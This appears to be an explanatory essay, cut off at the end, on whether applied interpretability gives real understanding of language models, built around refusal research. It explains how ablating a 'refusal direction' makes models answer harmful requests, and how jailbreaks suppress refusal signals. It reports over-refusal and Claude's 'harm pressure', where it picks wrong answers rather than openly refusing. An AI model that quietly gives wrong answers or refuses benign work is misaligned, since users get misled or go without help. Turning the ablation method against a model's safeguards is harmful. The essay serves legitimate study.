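# Has applied interpretability produced fundamental understanding of language models?

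## What would count as fundamental understanding of a language model?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Developers of language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, design a training process that sets billions of numerical weights. They don't write rules for how the finished model answers a question, declines a request or adds two numbers. Researchers have to work out afterwards how it does these things, which is why the field exists, and the model may not follow anything that should be called rules.

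Much interpretability research starts from a practical problem, such as a model that refuses requests it should accept, turns malicious after a little extra training, or gets a sum wrong. Researchers look inside the model to find out why. This work, called applied interpretability, has given developers some useful tools. Fundamental understanding means knowledge of how language models in general represent goals and produce behaviour. It is harder to judge whether applied interpretability has produced that knowledge, because a tool can work very well without it.

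Refusal is a good example. Developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 openly available models and found in each a single pattern in the model's internal numbers that controlled refusal. When the researchers erased the pattern, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers called the pattern the "refusal direction" because of its effect, but they could not say what it represented. They allowed that it might represent harm, or danger, or nothing that has a short name. Finding the pattern also doesn't explain how a model works out that a request is harmful.

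### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the token's vector x. Each computes something and adds it on:

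x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Every layer therefore reads from and adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer and token. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with every input, so activations are the natural place to look for what a model is doing with a particular sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes them as rich in information about the model's computation but opaque to a human reader.

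Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, but it can also introduce unintended behaviour.

### Finding, adding and removing a direction

Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that moving a vector one way makes it "more French" or "more positive in tone". The simplest method for finding such a direction is difference-in-means. Run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, record the activations at some layer and token, average each set, and subtract:

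d = mean(A) − mean(B)

Dividing d by its own length gives a vector r of length one, which keeps the direction and drops the distance. Two interventions follow. Steering adds a multiple α of the difference to an activation:

x′ = x + αd

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r. The dot product r · x measures how much of x points that way, and the formula takes away exactly that much:

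x′ = x − r (r · x)

Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, and a researcher wanted to find the direction that separates French from English. The researcher could use four sentences, one about the weather and one about cooking in each language. The French activations are (5, 4) and (3, 6), with mean (4, 5). The English activations are (2, 0) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the English mean from the French mean gives d = (3, 4), and dividing d by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8).

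| Sentence | Activation x | r · x | x after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, weather | (5, 4) | 6.2 | (1.28, −0.96) |
| French, cooking | (3, 6) | 6.6 | (−0.96, 0.72) |
| English, weather | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (1.28, −0.96) |
| English, cooking | (0, 2) | 1.6 | (−0.96, 0.72) |

After ablation, the two weather sentences have the same activation, and so do the two cooking sentences, so only the topic still distinguishes them. Steering by adding d to the English weather sentence's activation gives (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4), which is the French weather sentence's activation. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from activations. Using the values in the third column, the rule "French if r · x is above 3.9" classifies all four sentences correctly. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

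Real activations are messier than this example, but it can also show how the method goes wrong. Suppose the researcher had collected only French sentences about cooking and English sentences about the weather. The difference would be (3, 6) − (2, 0) = (1, 6). Adding it to the English weather sentence gives (3, 6), the French sentence about cooking. The supposed French direction changes the subject as well as the language, and the researcher could not tell this from the arithmetic. Arditi and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones, which differ both in what the user asks for and in what the model is about to do. Averaging over the two sets cannot separate these two differences.

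### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Difference-in-means only finds what somebody thought to contrast. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of searching without a list. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary entries, and each f is how strongly its entry is active. Training rewards the SAE for a close match to x and penalises it for using many entries at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. Researchers then try to name an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

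Such an entry is usually called a latent or a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model and for the property of the world it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. In the toy example, the vehicle is the arrow (0.6, 0.8) and the content is being in French. Finding a vehicle can be routine, but saying what it represents is an interpretation, and in the refusal case that question stayed open.

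The sum of an SAE's features never quite equals the activation, and a larger dictionary tends to split one feature into several finer ones, with no agreed way to decide which version is right. Researchers also disagree about whether SAEs are necessary. The usual argument for them is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that single neurons make no sense on their own. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly.

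Features are at most parts of an explanation. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation, so anyone who claims to have found one must explain how information gets from the input to the output. Researchers test the claim by switching off everything outside the proposed circuit and checking whether the model still produces the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain.

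### Applied, pragmatic and ambitious work

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes the goal of ambitious interpretability as fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao measures progress by comparing circuits. In 2022, researchers found that one simple behaviour of a small model involved more than two dozen attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), and their account left out the MLPs. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, where a channel is a small fraction of a head. But the group trained these models from scratch to be sparse, and Gao only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

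Applied work starts with a problem and stops when the problem is solved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses "applied" more narrowly, for work whose objective is a real present-day task, such as monitoring a deployed system for misuse. It calls its own approach "pragmatic". That approach also works on concrete tasks, but they are stand-ins for problems expected in future models. For example, a team might hide a goal in a model and see whether other researchers can extract it. The difference matters for planning research, but less for judging what the research has found. From here on, "applied" will cover both kinds of work, since a practical or safety problem sets the question in each.

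DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal in 2025. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had long pursued a similar goal, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. If these groups are going to produce general knowledge of language models, much of it will have to come from work on particular problems.

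### Four tests

A plausible explanation of a model's internals is not enough to show fundamental understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed contradictory mechanisms. In response, the paper collects criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science. Slightly regrouped, these criteria give four tests for a finding about a language model.

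One criterion is whether the account predicts the result of an intervention or an input that nobody used in building it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the test set in machine learning, the data that a developer holds back during training. An explanation that fits only the observations used to build it may just restate them. The refusal finding does well on this criterion because Arditi and colleagues extracted each direction from one set of instructions and tried it on others. A prediction counts for more if it could easily turn out false. It is fairly safe to predict that adding the French direction will produce French. It is riskier to predict that removing it will stop the model writing French but leave it able to translate from French, so we would learn more if that prediction held.

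Understanding the **mechanism** means knowing what produces the representation and what uses it. Williams and colleagues take a mechanism to be a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. For refusal, these would include the parts of the model that detect harm and write to the refusal direction, and the later parts that produce an apology when that direction is present. The account need not describe single neurons. Biologists explain things at the level of cells or organs, depending on what they want to know, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect one correct way of dividing up a network either. But the account must trace a chain of causes without large gaps. Gao argues that this matters in practice because a developer who does not know why a fix works cannot tell when it will stop working.

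Successful prediction does not guarantee fundamental understanding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and finds that they correspond to distinct directions. Yet steering with any of these directions has much the same effect on how often the model refuses. Someone who ran only the steering experiments could therefore predict the results equally well whether they believed that refusal had one direction or many.

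The third test is **scope**, meaning whether a finding holds in other models, preferably ones that differ in size, developer and training method. A finding about one model may be an accident of that model's training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a philosopher's contrast between two true generalisations, that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure and that all the members of a certain school board in 1964 were bald. Only the first helps predict new cases. The refusal finding does fairly well on this test because it held in thirteen models from five families, though Arditi and colleagues warn that it may not extend to larger or proprietary models. It also helps to identify what carries over between models, which in the refusal work was a method that produced a different vector in each one.

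**Unification.** Does the account explain behaviours other than the one that prompted it? Kuhn, the historian of science, treated scope and unification as a single virtue, but with language models it pays to separate them, because a finding can recur in every model and still concern only one behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to measure how well an explanation E ties together a set of observations x₁ to xₙ:

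log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that E assigns to all the observations together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the observations were independent. Suppose an account gives each of two odd behaviours a probability of one half. If they were independent, the probability of seeing both would be one quarter. If the account traces them to one cause, so that they appear together or not at all, the probability of seeing both is one half. The ratio is then 2, or one bit in base-two logarithms. An account that only lists behaviours scores zero, however many it lists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current interpretability methods often neglect this virtue and the search for general principles.

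Unification can conflict with the aims of applied work. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the refusal direction had little effect on the model's scores in general knowledge and mathematics, and early experiments suggested no change in its chat personality. That precision is useful in a tool, but a component that affects little besides refusal explains refusal at best.

A finding can also fail in the opposite way, by fitting any result and so predicting nothing. The claim that chat models "want to please" would cover flattery, needless apology and giving in to a persistent user, but it would also fit a model that refused to give in, since refusing pleases the developer. Gao's small circuits do well on mechanism, but their scope has yet to be shown outside the sparse models that Gao's group built for the purpose.

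None of the four tests has a natural pass mark. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures that ambitious researchers can devise for their own work, so these researchers use weaker measures to see any progress. Requiring a perfect score from applied work would settle the question before we looked at the evidence. It is more useful to compare how far each finding gets on each test.

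## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

The claim that a single direction controls refusal could mean that at least one direction can turn refusal on and off, or that only one can. Arditi and colleagues tested the first, weaker claim, and later experiments have mostly confirmed it for harmful requests. The title of their paper suggests the stronger claim, which later experiments contradict.

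### The original experiment

The thirteen chat models in the study ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (weights). The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at every layer for each of the tokens that come after the instruction. These tokens are the same in every conversation and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's, so the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun to answer. For each layer and token, the researchers subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The smaller of the two Llama 3 models has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

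They then tried every candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept one. To do this quickly, they scored how likely the model was to begin its answer with a refusal:

score = log [ P / (1 − P) ]

P is the total probability of the few tokens that usually open the model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". A positive score means that the model will probably refuse. The researchers chose the vector whose ablation gave the lowest average score on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to produce a positive average score on harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on those instructions almost unchanged. The vector also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where ablating it might only stop the model from writing "I".

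The final test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions that were not used in the search. The researchers ablated the vector at every layer and token, but added it only at the layer it came from. In the smaller Llama 3 model, ablation reduced the share of harmful instructions that the model answered with a standard refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. The ablated model could still repeat a refusal sentence when a user asked it to, so ablation had not just blocked certain words.

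### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Ablation and addition each test the hypothesis that the direction carries the signal to refuse. Either result could have contradicted it, but neither did. Arditi and colleagues therefore call the direction necessary for refusal, in the sense that the model rarely refuses harmful requests without it, and sufficient, in the sense that adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise accept.

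Showing that one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal does not rule out other directions with the same properties. Suppose a model computes three numbers for each request and refuses when they add up to more than 5. A harmful request gives (3, 2, 1), a total of 6, and a harmless one gives (0, 0, 0). Setting any one of the three numbers to zero brings the harmful total down to 5 or less, so the model answers. Adding 6 to any one of them makes the model refuse the harmless request. Each of the three corresponding directions is therefore necessary and sufficient by the experiment's standards.

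The result is also limited because the researchers picked their vector for its effect, and the other candidates may have done much worse. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated the selection on a newer model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and found only one candidate that passed. Some of the original thirteen vectors also passed narrowly. On harmless instructions, for example, adding the vector gave an average score of 7.7 in the smaller Llama 3 model but only 0.1 in the larger one. Ablation had small side effects partly because the selection threw out vectors with large ones. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction.

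The vector seems to represent more than a decision to refuse. Ablating it lowered all thirteen models' scores by one to six percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For example, the smaller Llama 3 model normally disputes the premise when someone asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. After ablation, it suggested reasons for the cover-up. The researchers also looked at four base models, the text predictors from which developers make chat models. Harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, moved the base models' activations along the same direction. Safety training apparently repurposed an existing representation, so the vector may partly reflect what the request is about.

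### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other directions that could control refusal. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks. They aimed for a vector that made the model answer harmful requests when they ablated it and refuse harmless requests when they added it, but otherwise left the model's behavior unchanged. In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means vector and lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average. Part of what the difference-in-means vector changes is therefore unnecessary for controlling refusal.

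They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone, in their sense, starts from a set of basis vectors b₁ to bₙ, each of length one and at right angles to the others. It contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The λ's cannot be negative because going backwards along a basis vector would work against refusal. The researchers trained the basis vectors so that mixtures of them would also control refusal, then tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, so infinitely many directions control refusal to some degree. However, adding dimensions made the weakest directions weaker, and in the smallest Gemma model performance dropped sharply beyond four. Larger Qwen models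 supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers, which leaves more room for separate directions.

A single quantity can decide whether the model refuses even when a cone of directions passes both tests. In the toy model, that quantity is the total, and the cone is three-dimensional because any direction made of non-negative amounts of the three numbers passes. For example, adding enough of r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) pushes the harmless total above 5. Ablating r turns (3, 2, 1) into (0.96, −0.72, 1), whose total is 1.24, so the model answers.

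Wollschläger and colleagues also found an effective direction at right angles to the difference-in-means vector. The toy model cannot produce one. The difference between its harmful and harmless averages is (3, 2, 1), and the harmful request has no component at right angles to that vector, so ablating such a direction would change nothing.

### Are the directions independent?

Two directions at right angles may still belong to one process, because later layers compute with the output of earlier ones. Suppose an activation is (3, 0), and the next layer adds to the second number any amount by which the first exceeds 1. The activation becomes (3, 2). If a researcher ablates the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 0) and the layer adds nothing, so removing the first direction also prevents the change along the second.

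Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. Ablating their new direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and the reverse was also true. They therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence. Write xₗ for the activation at layer l, and xₗ(−r) for the activation at that layer when r has been ablated throughout. Directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

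cos(xₗ, v) = cos(xₗ(−r), v) and cos(xₗ, r) = cos(xₗ(−v), r)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The standard is that ablating one direction must not change how strongly the other shows up. The search rewarded vectors for coming close to this standard across the first 90% of layers.

Several directions were close to independent and affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In the smallest Gemma model, ablating several of these directions together suppressed refusal more than ablating one, but ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain. The researchers conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal.

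That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Two directions can have no effect on each other and still affect the same later step, as the three numbers in the toy model do, and the search placed no constraint on the last tenth of the layers. The search was also biased towards agreement, because the researchers generated its target answers by intervening on the original difference-in-means vector. They say that using the same targets for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The experiments establish that there are several separate ways to influence refusal, but they don't establish that the model makes several separate decisions.

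### Different kinds of refusal

All these experiments concern harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests that are too incomplete to answer, that ask for things they cannot do, or that treat them as people with bodies and pasts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* extracted a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 such categories, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones each time. One category was over-refusal, in which a model declines a benign request that looks dangerous. The study used three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. These are some of the cosines between directions in the largest, Gemma 2 9B:

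| Categories compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Requests with no determinate answer and requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.80 |
| General safety and over-refusal | 0.63 |
| General safety and treating the model as a person | 0.23 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Chance differences between prompts can't explain the low values. Directions extracted repeatedly from different prompts in the same category had an average cosine of at least 0.95. Across categories, the directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests the model could not sensibly answer.

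*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also separates over-refusal from ordinary refusal. It found that accounting for 80% of the variation among activations takes substantially more directions for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. This doesn't show that over-refusal has more causes. The activations might vary because the benign requests cover more varied topics, and measuring variation doesn't reveal which parts of it affect the answer.

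Even so, steering with nearly any of the 11 directions made a model refuse more requests, both harmful and benign. The main comparison is not very informative by itself, because it used strengths at which most directions made the model refuse almost everything. Tests on Gemma at lower strengths are more useful. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of benign ones, while the direction for treating the model as a person made it refuse 95% of harmful prompts and 38% of benign ones. At a strength of 60, the second direction reached 100% and 66%, so it had much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and benign prompts as the first but needed about twice the strength.

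There was at least one exception. In Qwen, steering with the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rates close to their starting point.

The directions did affect how the models refused. One model was asked how to steal money from an old woman. When steered with the direction for treating the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. In Gemma, all the refusals examined for the first direction cited the model's own limitations. The pattern was weaker in the other models, and in Qwen the same direction mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

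Ablation separated the categories more clearly than steering did. After the researchers ablated a safety direction in Gemma, the model no longer refused any of the test prompts on hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics. It still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% of the prompts in each of the other three non-safety categories, so something other than that direction was sustaining those refusals.

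### Shared and specialised features

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* attributes these results to a common core of features surrounded by specialised ones. The researchers ran sparse autoencoders on the activation just before the model's answer and ranked the latents by how much more often they fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering with the average of the top ten latents for a category reproduced the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while random sets had much weaker effects. Combinations of the top-ranked latents closely matched the original direction for each category.

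The researchers then listed the top 1,000 latents for each category in Gemma, out of a dictionary of 16,384. Nearly 900 appeared in all 11 lists. The remaining latents appeared in one or a few lists and matched particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of largely the same latents.

The size of the shared core is uncertain because latents that never fire all get the same score, so ties could account for some of the overlap between such long lists. The meaning of the shared latents is also uncertain. The researchers used a language model to label them, and its description of one latent changed with the examples it was given. With examples from all the datasets, it described the latent as a response to requests for harmful public messages. With only requests beyond the model's abilities, it described the same latent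 as a response to unsupported media formats.

If the categories share a core component, ablating a direction made from a mixture of them should reduce refusal more widely than ablating a direction made from one. The paper's summary reports this pattern in Gemma, where no single-category direction changed more than 14% of the refusals in a common set of prompts, while a mixed direction changed 81%. In the detailed results, however, simple mixtures of all 11 categories changed between 27% and 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model and the size of the mixture, and results varied widely with the choice of prompts. In Qwen, directions from a single dataset did best. Each model probably uses some of the same machinery across categories, but a researcher cannot reliably isolate it by averaging.

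### Refuted or refined?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count the directions. It defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Each extra direction should improve control up to that number and add almost nothing beyond it. The paper tests sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counts an intervention as successful only if the model's answer remains coherent.

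For harmful requests, one direction was enough to control refusal, but it did not have to be a particular one. Directions extracted by all three statistical methods worked in Qwen, and those from two of the methods worked in Llama. This is good evidence for the weak claim and against the strong one.

Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety. They told a model to refuse every request and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Ablating the safety direction barely reduced these refusals. Ablating directions taken from refusals of harmless questions, even five at a time, did not reliably stop the refusals either. In Llama the refusals remained, and in Qwen the text became incoherent.

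Failing to find a simple means of control is weaker evidence than finding one, so such refusals may not need more than five directions. The researchers took the safety directions from prompts but the general ones from the end of finished answers, which may be the wrong place to find what starts a refusal. A model that refuses because it was instructed to may also be using its general ability to follow instructions.

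These results refine what Arditi and colleagues demonstrated and refute what many readers would take from their title. They showed that one direction can control the refusal of harmful requests, but they did not test other kinds of refusal or search for alternative directions. Changing one direction can be enough to control refusal even if several components normally produce it, because a large change to one component can outweigh the rest.

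*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits this view. It examines how the activations of Llama 3 8B shifted as safety training taught the model to refuse. One dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller directions at right angles to it represented features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and strengthened or weakened the dominant one. Someone who intervened only on the dominant direction could therefore control refusal without discovering the others.

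### How well does the claim predict?

The weak claim does well on the prediction test. It implies that the same kind of search will find an effective direction in a chat model that nobody has yet examined. Wollschläger and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found one in models newer than the original thirteen. The prediction could have failed, since newer training methods might have spread refusal across many directions. But it doesn't specify which layer to use or what the vector will be, so each model requires a new search.

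The strong claim implied riskier predictions, and they failed. If refusal had only one direction, a direction at right angles to it should have affected refusal only by changing the first. The representationally independent directions affected refusal without changing the first. Ablating the one direction should also have ended refusals of every kind, but many non-safety refusals remained.

The refined account, in which several components feed a shared tendency to refuse, fits these results, but researchers largely developed it in response to them. It does not predict how many components a model will have or which refusals will survive the removal of one. Its main success is predicting that directions from unlike categories lead to the same trade-off, but that prediction is fairly safe, because any strong push towards refusal is likely to affect harmful and benign requests alike. A harder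 test would be to locate the shared tendency at a particular layer and check whether its strength predicts refusal in all 11 categories, even after individual components are ablated.

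## How does a model get from recognising harm to refusing?

The mechanism test for refusal is whether we can identify what writes to the refusal direction and what reads from it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which builds on the work of Arditi and colleagues, suggests that a model's early and middle layers compute whether to refuse before the model writes the result to the residual stream.

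Tracing that earlier computation can explain mistakes. In one example from the same work, a prompt about hugging activated a feature for sexual content, and that feature had the largest effect on whether the model refused. The refusal direction alone would not have shown that the model had confused hugging with sexual content.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Arditi and colleagues' contrast mixes recognition of harm with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), separated the two by studying cases where one occurs without the other. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the tokens that normally come between the request and the answer. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The model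 has processed the entire request by both tokens, so it has the same information at each.

The researchers grouped activations into two clusters, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted, and averaged each cluster. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for instructions that the model wrongly accepted or refused.

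| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful instruction | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Refuses a harmless instruction | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

The activations group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues point out that the later token may also represent harmfulness, and that the model may have misjudged the harmful requests it accepts and the harmless ones it refuses. To test this, they took a difference-in-means direction from each position. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering could not distinguish them.

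To solve this, they added a question to the prompt asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed that to "No".

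This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction, because a vector that only encouraged refusal would not have produced "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction produced "No" for the bomb request too, so the word could appear whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. When a reader asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between two words, Zhao replied that the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer.

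A model sometimes complies with a harmful request even though it has an internal signal that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts, which users design to get around refusal, produced a weak refusal signal but often a strong harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the harmfulness signal. A detector based on this signal in the model Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

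However, this is knowledge only in a limited sense. The information is present at one token, and changing it changes the model's answer to a direct question about harm, but that doesn't show that the information affected whether the model complied. Some failures don't follow this pattern. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) found that some jailbreaks weaken recognition as well as refusal, and *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks suppress both directions before the model begins its answer. The signal is also narrower than a moral judgement, at least in OLMo-3. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that refusal in that model depends on a cue for harm and is mostly unaffected by broader moral content.

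### How a model recognises a harmful request

Zhao and colleagues located a signal for harm but did not trace how the model computes it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attempted to trace this in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features, many of which a person can name. For a given prompt, the graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Because the graph describes the replacement rather than Claude itself, the researchers checked important links by suppressing or activating the same features in Claude.

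Claude usually begins a refusal with "I", so researchers traced backwards from that word to find what leads to it. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These request features combine with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant to activate general features for harmful requests and refusals, which make "I" more likely.

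The researchers found the same arrangement when they estimated connections across prompts in general. Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking, feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request. The harm-specific features are mostly active on ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first stage of training, while the general features are mostly active on conversations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to a common refusal response. This would explain Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary more with the type of harm than refusal directions do.

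Weng and colleagues found broader support for this idea by comparing 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and further training did not systematically make it easier to detect. But in all 18 pairs, that training strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal on harmful prompts.

Recognition seems to prevent refusals for lack of knowledge, rather than trigger them. In Claude, "can't answer" features are active by default when the model speaks as an assistant, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. Claude says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. Activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport.

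This account predicts that Claude will answer a question even when it doesn't know the answer, if the name in the question is familiar enough to suppress the default. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy did not write, and several of the "known answer" features were weakly active. Suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. But the account is incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. If other models work similarly, this account would help explain why ablating a safety direction in Gemma left in place many refusals that were due to lack of ability.

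Recognition can also come too late. In one prompt, the first letters of several words spelled "bomb", and the user asked Claude to put them together and explain how to make one. Separate features promoted each letter, and no feature represented the whole word before Claude wrote it. Claude began to answer, but features for making a bomb became active on its own phrase "To make a bomb", and it stopped at the start of the next sentence. When the researchers activated one of these features as soon as the word "BOMB" appeared, Claude could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. After writing "BOMB", Claude had identified the subject but had not yet connected it with the request for instructions.

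### Harm pressure on multiple-choice questions

Attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to one token over another. In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a case in which refusal affects which token the model attends to.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Claude picked wrong answers rather than openly refusing, an effect the researchers call harm pressure.

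One explanation is that the statement changes which answer the model represents as true. The researchers tested this with a feature that is normally active on correct answers. The feature became less active under harm pressure, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one.

The evidence is against another explanation, that the model selects the correct answer as usual and a later layer reverses the choice. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct option and copy its letter forward. If the reversal came later, these heads would still attend mainly to the correct option. They did not, so something must already have interfered with their attention.

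To see how, we need one more detail of attention. A head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from each earlier token, and it copies more from tokens with higher scores:

score = q · k

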